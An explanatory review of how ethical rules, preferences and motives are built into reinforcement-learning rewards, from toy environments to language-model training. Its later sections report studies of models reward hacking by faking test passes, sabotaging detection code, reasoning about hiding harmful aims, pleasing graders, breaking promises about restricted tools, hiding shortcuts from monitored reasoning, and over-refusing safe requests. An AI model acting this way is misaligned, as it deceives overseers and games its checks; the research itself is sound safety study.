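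An environment with three states shows how much damage the mistake can do. In the common state, the agent gets a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M, and from there it returns to the common state. The policy with the highest average reward per step is to keep repeating this cycle.

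With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this policy earns an average of 0.97. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1, only a hundredth of the terminal goal's reward, instead of −1. Going round earns an average of 0.99 by the learned reward, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.00. So the agent stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

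This error is likely because people's choices depend on what they expect to happen next. The value of a state includes the rewards expected to follow from it.

| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The instrumental goal is unpleasant in itself but almost as valuable as the terminal goal, because it is one step away from it. In this example, a learned reward of 98% true reward and slightly over 2% value traps the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed proportion of value, however small, the agent gets trapped if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

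They also prove that a common method of reward learning can produce the most extreme version of the error. In this method, people compare pairs of short clips and are assumed to prefer the clip with more reward. If people instead take into account where each clip leads, and the clips are a single step long, with enough data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. An agent trained on that reward gets stuck at the instrumental goal for any ε below 1, provided M is large enough. At ε = 0.01, an M above about 1.01 is enough.

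The theorems about getting stuck apply only to this environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever people can't often return to their end goal but can easily linger at a step towards it. They cite an agent that learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from professional transcripts. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards recovery, but a cured patient needs no more sessions, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

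A designer who writes the reward by hand can avoid the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a bonus for progress leaves the best policy unchanged if the agent loses a matching amount when it undoes that progress. But the designer has to know which part of the reward is for progress and which is for the goal, and people's choices don't show this. The same difficulty arises with rules. Carers knock on residents' doors to respect their privacy, and a robot that learned to value the knocking itself might knock repeatedly.

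### Seeking out the exception to a rule

An agent can also deliberately trigger a rule's exception as a means of earning reward. Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), calls this norm avoidance and illustrates it with a version of the "vegan" Pac-Man in which the exception lets Pac-Man eat an adjacent orange ghost to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns points, so the highest-scoring policy is to move next to orange ghosts in order to eat them, which obeys the rule as written but defeats its purpose.

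Increasing the rule weight λ doesn't help, because the penalty is 0 whenever the exception applies. If anything, a higher λ makes the exception more attractive compared with breaking the rule outright. This could be dangerous in a care home. A robot that earns reward for giving medicine, and may give it without consent in an emergency, would gain by letting an emergency develop.

People do this too. Alcaraz mentions reports that some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could go outside. Someone who wanted a dog anyway did nothing wrong by walking it, so the two cases differ in why the person got the dog.

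Alcaraz's definition avoids referring to mental states. In outline, a step is norm avoidant if an exception has suspended the norm, the agent does what the norm would otherwise forbid, and the agent has no adequate excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- Something other than the agent triggered the exception, and no route to the agent's goal complies with the norm.
- The agent triggered the exception while following a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and no compliant route would have avoided triggering it.

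Alcaraz calls this definition preliminary. Taken literally, it requires both excuses, so behaviour that Alcaraz counts as correct in the fourth of these six test cases would be wrong under it.

| Case | Situation | Correct behaviour | Policies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is, and there is no other route. | Drive on the pavement | None |
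| 2 | The same, but there is a longer route. | Take the longer route | Reward-maximising, Lex |
| 3 | An agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it has used less than it needs. It could use too little on purpose, then buy energy to store. | Use what it needs and don't buy | Reward-maximising |
| 4 | The same, but it uses less because it shares energy with its neighbours. | Share, then buy | Reward-maximising, Lex, Lex-C |
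| 5 | A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for extra passengers, then speed. | Leave on time | Reward-maximising |
| 6 | The same, but serving a busy stop is a goal too, and the tram can make up time by shortening its next stop. | Wait, then shorten the next stop | Reward-maximising |

The reward-maximising policy got one case right, while of Alcaraz's three methods, Lex got four right, Lex-C five and Lex-O six. All three rank their objectives in strict order instead of adding them up. Lex first minimises violations, then minimises its use of exceptions it triggered itself, and only then maximises reward. It treats an exception as triggered by the agent if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Lex-C also prefers to comply when something else triggered the exception, so it takes the longer route in case 2. Lex-O makes an allowance for exceptions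 the agent triggered on the way to another goal, so it both shares and buys energy in case 4.

These environments are small and deterministic, with only a handful of states each, and Alcaraz designed them to cover the combinations of conditions in the definition. In an environment with chance events, even the correct behaviour might be different. The reward-maximising policy is also a weak baseline because it doesn't take the norms into account, and in cases 3, 4 and 6 it breaks the rule. An agent that avoided violations but could exploit exceptions would have been a better comparison.

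Ward and colleagues' definition separates cases 3 and 4. If the agent could buy energy from the grid anyway, it would stop using too little in case 3, but an agent that cared about its neighbours would still share in case 4. Lex-O instead checks whether the agent's action is also one of the best ways to reach some goal on the designer's list. If owning a dog were on that list, Lex-O could excuse an agent that got one only to go outside. Alcaraz sets aside agents that lie about their intentions, since an agent using these methods can't, but a convenient second goal can provide a pretext without any lying.

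### Whether intentions should count

Some philosophers think that intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible, which would justify leaving them out of a reward function, at least for judging permissibility. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thinks it would be absurd to tell him that the answer depends on whether he aims at the factory or the children. He needs to know what the bombs will do and what is at stake in the war. Thomson also used the loop version of the trolley problem to argue that a few extra metres of track can't make much moral difference, even if many people's first reaction is that they do.

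T. M. Scanlon develops a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). When we decide what to do, we look at the reasons for and against each action, not at our own motives. Motives affect what an action means to other people and help us predict what somebody will do next. On this view, the two carers were equally entitled to take the old man to the bench. The colleague's spite is a reason to think badly of the colleague, and perhaps to check on the other resident more often.

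The hardest cases for this view are ones where the motive seems to make the act wrong. Suppose two employers reject the same applicant, one because of her qualifications and the other because of her race. Most people would say the second employer wronged her, and such a rejection is often illegal, even though both employers send her the same letter. Scanlon accepts that motives can matter in some cases like this, but thinks something further explains why, such as the insult that discrimination conveys. A designer might still want a hiring program's reward to distinguish between the two rejections.

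Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right about permissibility, intentions remain useful for prediction. The two CoinRun agents did equally well until somebody moved the coin. A designer could therefore leave intentions out of the reward and instead vary the training environment so that agents with different aims behave differently and earn different rewards. For example, a robot that annoys people into leaving the lounge would no longer benefit from doing so in a training environment where it had to clean around them. This approach is practical, but it only works for the aims the designer thinks to test.

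The other option is to put more into the state. Mathematically, a state can include the agent's current plan, or a record of who triggered an exception, which is how Alcaraz's methods work. In an example from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a trolley is heading for one person. The agent's first switch sends it towards five, but a second switch can then send it down an empty track. Throwing the first switch is fine if the agent plans to throw the second, but terrible otherwise. If the state includes the plan, the reward can depend on it at the first switch, before anybody is hurt.

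It is much harder to make sure that the agent is following the plan it records. If the designer penalises bad plans, an agent can avoid the penalty by changing its plan or by changing only what it records. The second may be easier to learn, particularly for language models that write their plans in words.

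## Rules, preferences and motives in language-model training

Developers first train a language model to imitate a large amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to adjust how it answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same prompt. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its score for an answer becomes the reward. The conversation so far is the state, and the answer is the action.

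This arrangement removes one difficulty that the care robot had. If the resident tells a chatbot in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart pills, the reward can depend on what she said because it is part of the conversation. The robot also had rounds to finish, but a chatbot's task is just to give answers that people prefer, so a single preference score replaces both R_own and R_others. Rules affect that score only if people happen to think of them when they compare answers.

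### Asking about rules separately

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was an early attempt to give rules a separate term in the reward function. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for it, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not pretending to be human. People were given two tasks. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they were shown a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and judged whether they had succeeded. Data from the first task trained preference models, and data from the second trained a rule model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had kept each rule.

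Sparrow's training data made the distinction that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find missing from current methods, between people's judgements about a norm and their overall preferences. Somebody could enjoy a confident medical diagnosis and still report that it broke the rule against medical advice. The reward then added the two judgements together:

R = preference score + (1/n) · Σ rule scoreᵢ − penalties for length and bad formatting

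where n is the number of rules. The preference and rule scores have different ranges, so Glaese and colleagues subtracted a running average from each and divided by its running standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies.

As a result, nobody chooses λ directly, and it changes during training. The penalty for breaking a rule grows as violations become rarer. Suppose a rule's score is 1 when Sparrow keeps the rule and 0 when it doesn't. If half of the answers break the rule, a violation lowers the normalised score by 2. If one answer in a hundred breaks it, a violation lowers the score by about 10.

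Training on preferences alone made people like the model's answers much more, but it also made the model easier to talk into breaking rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, as did adding hostile questions to the training prompts, and doing both reduced them most. When people tried to make the full system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

People probably do sometimes prefer answers that break rules. But many of the people who compared answers had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking answers without noticing. The rule term also failed to help with some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had too little data on some of these rules, and that Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a bad answer.

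Sparrow also used the scores after training, to choose the best of eight candidate answers. Instead of adding, Glaese and colleagues here multiplied a preference factor between 0 and 1 by the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A rule score of 0 makes the total 0, but a score just above 0 has a much weaker effect. Suppose the rule model is 99% sure that an answer breaks one of 23 rules and certain that it keeps the others. The geometric mean is then 0.01 to the power of 1/23, or 0.82, so the answer loses only 18% of its score. It still scores higher than an average answer that keeps every rule, provided people would prefer it to an average answer more than 61% of the time.

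### Fitting a weight to each rule

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to write a rule term without relying on people's comparisons of answers. They had found that such comparisons can distort a rule. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. In another, the trained model refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators' instructions hadn't specified how often to include a bad refusal among the answers to a safe request, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score refusals highly whether or not the request was safe.

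Mu and colleagues instead split their policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's morals. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for a completion c, meaning an answer, to a prompt p is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is a feature of the answer, usually one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is that feature's weight. This is the combined reward with a separate λ for every rule. A violation now comes in degrees, but they are degrees of the grader's confidence, not of how serious the violation is. If the grader is 60% sure that an answer is judgemental, the answer gets 60% of the penalty.

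To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by how well they followed the policy. A program then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each answer's total was at least 1 higher than any worse answer's. An invented example shows how this works for a request to write malware.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule penalty | Total |
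|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Refusal that lectures the user | 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | −3.7 | −1.7 |

These are the smallest penalties that keep the answers' scores 1 apart. Mu and colleagues also kept their weights as small as possible without causing more ranking mistakes, much as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues looked for the smallest λ that works. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' guarantee covers every policy in a known environment, whereas the fitted weights have been checked only against the sample answers. If the model later produces a malware answer with a helpfulness score above 4.0, that answer will rank above the plain refusal.

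Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They used five values between −1 and 1 in one run and ten times those values in another. The table compares these with the fitted weights and with two models that had no rule term. (The paper's appendix has the headings of the first two columns of results the wrong way round, as its text and other results make clear.)

| Reward | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | Refusals in the right style |
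|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Hand-set rule weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set rule weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Fitted rule weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

With the larger weights, the model produced less disallowed content but refused more safe requests, rather like the delivery robot that stayed at its charger. Unlike the robot's rules, though, Mu and colleagues' rules also penalise refusing a safe request, and that penalty was ten times larger too. Labelling mistakes may explain some of the extra refusals. Software decided which training prompts the model should refuse, people disagreed with about one in ten of those decisions, and a larger weight trains the model more strongly on the mistakes.

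In a test with larger models, human judges found that 97% of the answers from the model with fitted rule weights had no disallowed content, and that it complied with 97% of safe requests. The model trained on human safety comparisons scored 100% and 85%. We can't conclude that rules are better than preferences in general, because better instructions to the annotators might have closed much of the gap. The judges were also members of the research team, although they didn't know which model had written each answer. More convincingly, when Mu and colleagues added the rule term to the reward model trained on human safety comparisons, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points. Both runs used the same annotator comparisons, so the rule term must have supplied something the comparisons lacked.

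The method depends heavily on the grader. The largest grader classified 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%. Mu and colleagues chose behaviour that is easy to describe in yes-or-no statements, and they expect more difficulty with subjective tasks such as writing a good essay.

### A rubric for every prompt

Since 2025, researchers have extended this approach to such tasks by writing a separate list of criteria, or rubric, for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions this way. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

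Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about chest pain. The rubric gives a weight of 1 to telling them to call an ambulance and a weight of 0.3 to each of five minor criteria, such as explaining medical terms. An answer that meets all five minor criteria but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 1.5 out of 2.5, or 0.6. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance gets 0.4. The minor criteria together outweigh the essential one, just as a large enough gain outweighs a penalty for theft.

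Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum. The judge can give a low rating to an answer that leaves out the ambulance, however well it meets the other criteria. But the designer can no longer see how each criterion affected the rating.

The best version trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on the medical test HealthBench than models trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, written by doctors, so some of the improvement may come from training for that style of marking. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was 7%.

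*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, adds a veto, so that an answer that fails a critical criterion gets no credit for the others. They needed it partly because their model had learned to open its answers with praise for the user or for the answer itself, which raised its scores without improving the answers. They wrote another rubric to detect such praise, and failing it triggers the veto. The trained model improved by an average of 5.2% on tests of open-ended writing and conversation, but it isn't clear how much of that was due to the veto.

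A veto stops other merits from outweighing a violation that has definitely happened, but the model may still learn to risk violations because training maximises the average reward. A way of answering that fails the critical criterion 5% of the time loses only 5% of its expected reward, and a slightly more impressive style can make up for that. Some researchers therefore train a separate model of harm and cap its average score.

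### Moral rewards in a simple game

Rubrics mix many considerations, so it is hard to tell which of them a model has learned. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used a much simpler setting, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They fine-tuned a language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with the moral rewards they had tested on small game-playing agents. The model chose between two labelled actions, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Its reward was one of four: its own payoff, the utilitarian sum of both payoffs, the deontological penalty for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, or its own payoff together with that penalty.

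Adding the penalty to the model's own payoff gives R_own + λ·R_rules. In the earlier study, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3, so any penalty above 1 removes the immediate gain from defecting.

Tennant and colleagues found that the moral rewards could teach the model moral strategies and make it unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned first. But the model's behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma is limited evidence of what it has learned. The utilitarian reward and the penalty both favour cooperating with a cooperator, and a model that had simply learned to pick the label for cooperation would also cooperate.

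Tennant and colleagues therefore tested the models on four other games without further training. In one, Defective Coordination, both players do best if both defect. A utilitarian agent should defect there, while an agent with a habit of cooperating would not. The rule against defecting on somebody who has just cooperated could also conflict with the utilitarian reward in this game. Some, but not all, of the moral strategies carried over to other games. The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the action labels but kept the games otherwise the same. So at least part of what the models had learned was probably a preference for a word rather than for fairness or other people's payoffs.

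Models without this training don't reliably behave morally in such games either. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, in which each player gains by letting the others contribute to something that benefits everyone. The prompts described situations with an obvious moral side. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so would lower their own payoff. Some may have done so because they misunderstood the task as a game they were supposed to win, not because they lacked concern for others.

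*MoralReason* (2025) trains a model to follow a particular moral framework, such as utilitarianism, and tries to teach it the reasoning as well as the choice by rewarding reasoning that fits the framework. It then tests the model on unfamiliar scenarios with a prompt that doesn't mention the framework. This is a better test of whether the model learned a general principle than repeating the training game would be. However, it still measures only the model's choices, and several motives can lead to the same choice.

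### The same cheating under two descriptions

An experiment at Anthropic shows that the results of training can depend heavily on something other than the reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studies reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that allowed such cheating. For example, a program could exit before the tests ran, which made them appear to succeed. The model learned to cheat on nearly every task where it could.

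It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to hide harmful aims.

The researchers then changed the prompt slightly to describe cheating as acceptable and repeated the training. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour on the wider tests fell by 75% to 90%.

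The cheating earned the same reward in both versions, but it broke a rule in only one. The difference is like that between the two carers who let a resident smoke indoors, one because an exception applies and the other because the resident is making a fuss. A record of actions and rewards would look almost the same in both versions, yet the model behaved very differently afterwards. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from ordinary text that cheating goes together with other kinds of bad behaviour, so when it learns to cheat against the designer's wishes, it picks up some of that other behaviour too. When cheating is allowed, there is no such connection.

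Alternatively, the model may have learned to misbehave only in conversations that contained the new line in the prompt, which the wider tests lacked. This could account for some of the improvement without any difference in motive. Earlier training on documents about cheating may also have made the model connect cheating with other misconduct more strongly than usual. In either case, a designer could not have predicted the difference from the rewards alone.

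### Pleasing the grader

A model can also learn to aim at the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray technical data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

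Examples like this are only suggestive, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and it can distrust claims in its prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs directly by fine-tuning it on invented articles and textbooks that presented a claim as fact, for instance that graders reward list comprehensions over for-loops in Python code.

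Changing one belief isn't enough. If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may want to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like them, or the articles may just have brought them to mind. So Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the model. One learned that the grader wants list comprehensions and the developers want for-loops, and the other learned the opposite. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions minus how often the second does. With invented figures, it separates three possibilities:

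| What the model follows | Grader wants comprehensions, developers want loops | Grader wants loops, developers want comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 90% | 20% | +70 |
| The developers | 20% | 90% | −70 |
| Its own habit | 90% | 90% | 0 |

This is similar to moving the coin in CoinRun, except that Højmark and colleagues moved what the model believed about the reward.

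They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps stayed small when the articles instead set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so the training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

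The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. A model like this could keep every promise in a test where it thinks the grader rewards honesty, and break promises where it thinks the grader rewards results. The designer's R_rules would then have taught the model to recognize when honesty is rewarded.

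Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose motives they knew more about. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 33 points on list comprehensions before another group trained it to cheat, and 86 points afterwards. Højmark's group also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On one set of short programming tasks, the test correctly identified which party each model favoured.

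The trend could still have other explanations. Later versions of o3 had been graded more, so they may have treated articles about graders as more relevant or believable. The comparison between users and developers doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't involve a grader. The tested versions also came from partway through training, so the results don't show how a released model behaves.

Even a large grader gap doesn't establish a model's ultimate goal. The grader's approval might be the goal itself, or a means of preventing training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that there are several related motives, that some are at least as plausible as wanting reward, and that they carry different risks. The definitions of intention in the previous section could in principle distinguish some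 of these motives, but only if someone could vary the grader's approval independently of the model's other possible goals.

### Penalising what the model writes

A designer might hope to influence a model's motives more directly by scoring the reasoning it writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures.

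| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in far fewer words, so someone who judged the penalty by those words would have thought it was working.

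In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Training makes any penalised wording less common, so a model can stop mentioning shortcuts without intending to deceive anyone. Whether or not the model intended to deceive, the designer's practical problem is that its reasoning has become a worse guide to what it is doing.

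This is a particular concern for methods such as *MoralReason* that deliberately reward moral reasoning, because a model could learn to write like a utilitarian while choosing on some other basis. Testing its choices in unfamiliar scenarios gives some protection, as long as in some of them the written principle and the other likely motives lead to different choices.

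## Keeping goals, interests and rules apart

The combined reward is a sum, so a large enough gain can outweigh a rule. A designer can avoid this by keeping R_own, R_others and R_rules separate and using them to choose the agent's actions without adding them together. Researchers disagree about whether this separation is ever necessary.

### One number or several

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting company. They think a weighted sum can represent several objectives, so they see little need for methods designed specially for that case, which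 in their view seldom generalise.

Critics replied that a scalar reward is a special case, a list with one entry, so a method that works for lists of any length also works for scalars, whereas adding up a list loses information. Suppose a care robot gets a reward of 3. That could be 5 for its task and −2 for a resident's discomfort, or 3 for its task and no discomfort. If the home later decides that discomfort should count double, an agent that learned about the two separately can recalculate, but one that saw only totals has to learn again from new rewards. The critics also found the pebble collector alarming, because nothing in its reward would stop it from harming people to get more pebbles.

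The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues made a claim about what could produce intelligence, and their critics concede that the difficulty of writing a good scalar reward doesn't refute it. A designer of ethical rewards has more reason to care whether a weighted sum can produce the behaviour they want.

### What a weighted sum misses

A vector reward is a list of numbers, such as (R_own, R_others, R_rules), and its return is a list too. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. The front usually contains many policies, so the designer still needs a way to choose one.

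Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual solution, a utility function that turns the list of returns into one number. The agent has to apply it to the totals, not to each step. Suppose a robot visits Ann and then Ben, each visit is worth 1 to the person visited and 0 to the other, and the utility function takes the smaller of the two numbers. The function gives 0 at each step but 1 when applied to the totals, (1, 1).

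For a weighted sum the order makes no difference, so the designer can add the rewards before training. But a weighted sum can select only policies on the convex hull, which leaves out parts of the Pareto front. Suppose the medicine robot's fast delivery earns 20 with a 0.25% chance of a collision, its slow delivery earns 15 with a 0.2% chance, and staying at the charger earns 0 with no risk. No weighted sum selects the slow delivery, but a utility function that rejects any risk above 0.2% and then compares the rewards does.

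This assumes that the robot can't randomise. If it drove fast on 80% of days and stayed at its charger on the rest, it would earn 16 on average, also with a 0.2% average risk, which is better than driving slowly. But the residents would go without medicine one day in five, which seems a good reason not to let it randomise.

### Strict priority

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) wanted agents that could follow rules like Asimov's laws of robotics, some of which take absolute priority over others. Their agents rank objectives in the same way, which is called a lexicographic ordering. In the simpler version, the agent separately estimates each action's return for every objective. It keeps only the actions that are best for the first objective, then only those among them that are best for the second, and so on.

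An example from Alcaraz shows how this differs from a weighted sum. A self-driving taxi detects a customer in a city where the speed limit is 50 km/h. Because there is a parking spot nearby, the taxi must not stop in the road.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
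| Drive to the parking spot at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

If the taxi minimizes violations first, it discards the first and last actions and drives at 50 km/h. If it maximizes a weighted sum instead, it stops in the road unless the weight λ is above 40. If stopping earned 1,000 instead of 100, λ would have to be above 940 to prevent this, but under the strict ordering the taxi would still drive at 50 km/h.

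*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses this to make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Changing the penalty for every violation from −1 to −1,000 multiplies each policy's return from violations by 1,000, so the policies keep the same order and those with the fewest expected violations are still the best. The paper also trains agents with a weighted sum, where the size of the penalty still matters. A penalty of −1 with a weight of 26 has the same effect as a penalty of −26 with a weight of 1, so the designer still has to find the weight, for example by ethical embedding.

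Skalse and colleagues proved that their algorithms converge to the right policy under standard conditions, and found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. They also compared their agents with ones trained under limits on harm. In one test, a car had to cross a busy junction and received a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for each collision. The cars trained by each algorithm had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but they still learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. A designer whose first priority was avoiding collisions would probably disagree, and prefer a car that stayed still until it had learned to avoid them.

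### When the risk is never zero

Strict priority can also make the agent ignore its task. In another of their tests, an agent had to cross a large grid to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe squares, with a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at every step. The safest agents earned no reward. A different algorithm with the same strict priorities produced agents that were somewhat less safe but earned the most reward of any trained to limit harm. They may have earned more only because they didn't put safety first as reliably.

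The same problem occurred in a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. When the rule against eating ghosts had strict priority, the agent stayed at its starting position, where it couldn't break the rule.

Pac-Man had an option with no risk, but the medicine robot may not. Suppose it has a 0.2% chance of a collision if it makes a slow delivery, and a 0.1% chance of tripping somebody if it stays at its charger. It would stay at the charger, but if parking by the window lowered the risk to 0.0999%, it would move there, even if that made it useless for the rest of the day. The robot's task affects its choice only when two options have exactly the same risk, which almost never happens when the robot has to estimate the risks.

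The usual remedy is a tolerance, which lets the agent treat nearly equal options as equal. Alcaraz illustrates it with three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent chooses a. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent keeps a and c as options and chooses c for its higher reward. It would choose c even if c's reward were only 10.01, because it accepts extra risk within the tolerance for any gain in reward. It would reject b even if b's reward were a million, because b's risk is outside the tolerance.

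Tolerances also add up, because the agent can use them at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that a tolerance of τ can eventually lower the return from the top objective by up to τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is equivalent to 30 violations. In one of Alcaraz's taxi tests, an agent with a tolerance of 1 committed one violation by taking a short cut over a pavement, and earned more reward. The strict agent didn't take the short cut.

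### A budget for harm

A designer can instead set a fixed limit on harm. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent gets a reward and a separate cost at each step. It maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost within a set limit.

Suppose one action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, another has a reward and cost of 0, and the budget for expected cost is 0.3. An agent that takes the first action with probability x has an expected reward of 10x and an expected cost of x. The best it can do within the budget is x = 0.3, so it takes the first action 30% of the time and the second 70%, for an expected reward of 3.

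| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within budget? | Combined total, λ = 9 | Combined total, λ = 10 | Combined total, λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 10 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% first, 70% second | 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Always the second action | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent maximised reward minus λ times cost, it would always take the first action when λ was below 10 and always take the second when λ was above 10. At exactly 10, both actions and every mixture of them would tie. No scalar reward for the two actions can make a mixture better than both, because the mixture's expected reward is an average of the two actions' rewards.

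An algorithm can find the critical value of 10 without the designer knowing it in advance. It starts with λ at 0 and adjusts it after each trial, raising it if the cost was over budget and lowering it if the cost was under. Suppose it adds the cost minus 0.3 each time, and the agent always takes the best action for the current λ. The agent takes the first action 15 times, which raises λ by 0.7 each time to 10.5. It then takes the second action, which lowers λ by 0.3 each time, until λ is below 10 again. After that, λ stays close to 10. The rises and falls can balance only if the agent takes the first action in 3 trials out of 10, so its average behaviour is the mixture we wanted. But at any moment it is following one of the pure policies, so the designer has to average over training or let the agent choose at random.

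The λ that the algorithm finds, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the rule weight from the combined reward, but here the designer chooses a budget and the algorithm works out the weight. The budget is often easier to discuss. The managers of a care home could debate whether to accept two collisions in every thousand deliveries, but would struggle to say whether a collision should count for 5,000 or 7,500.

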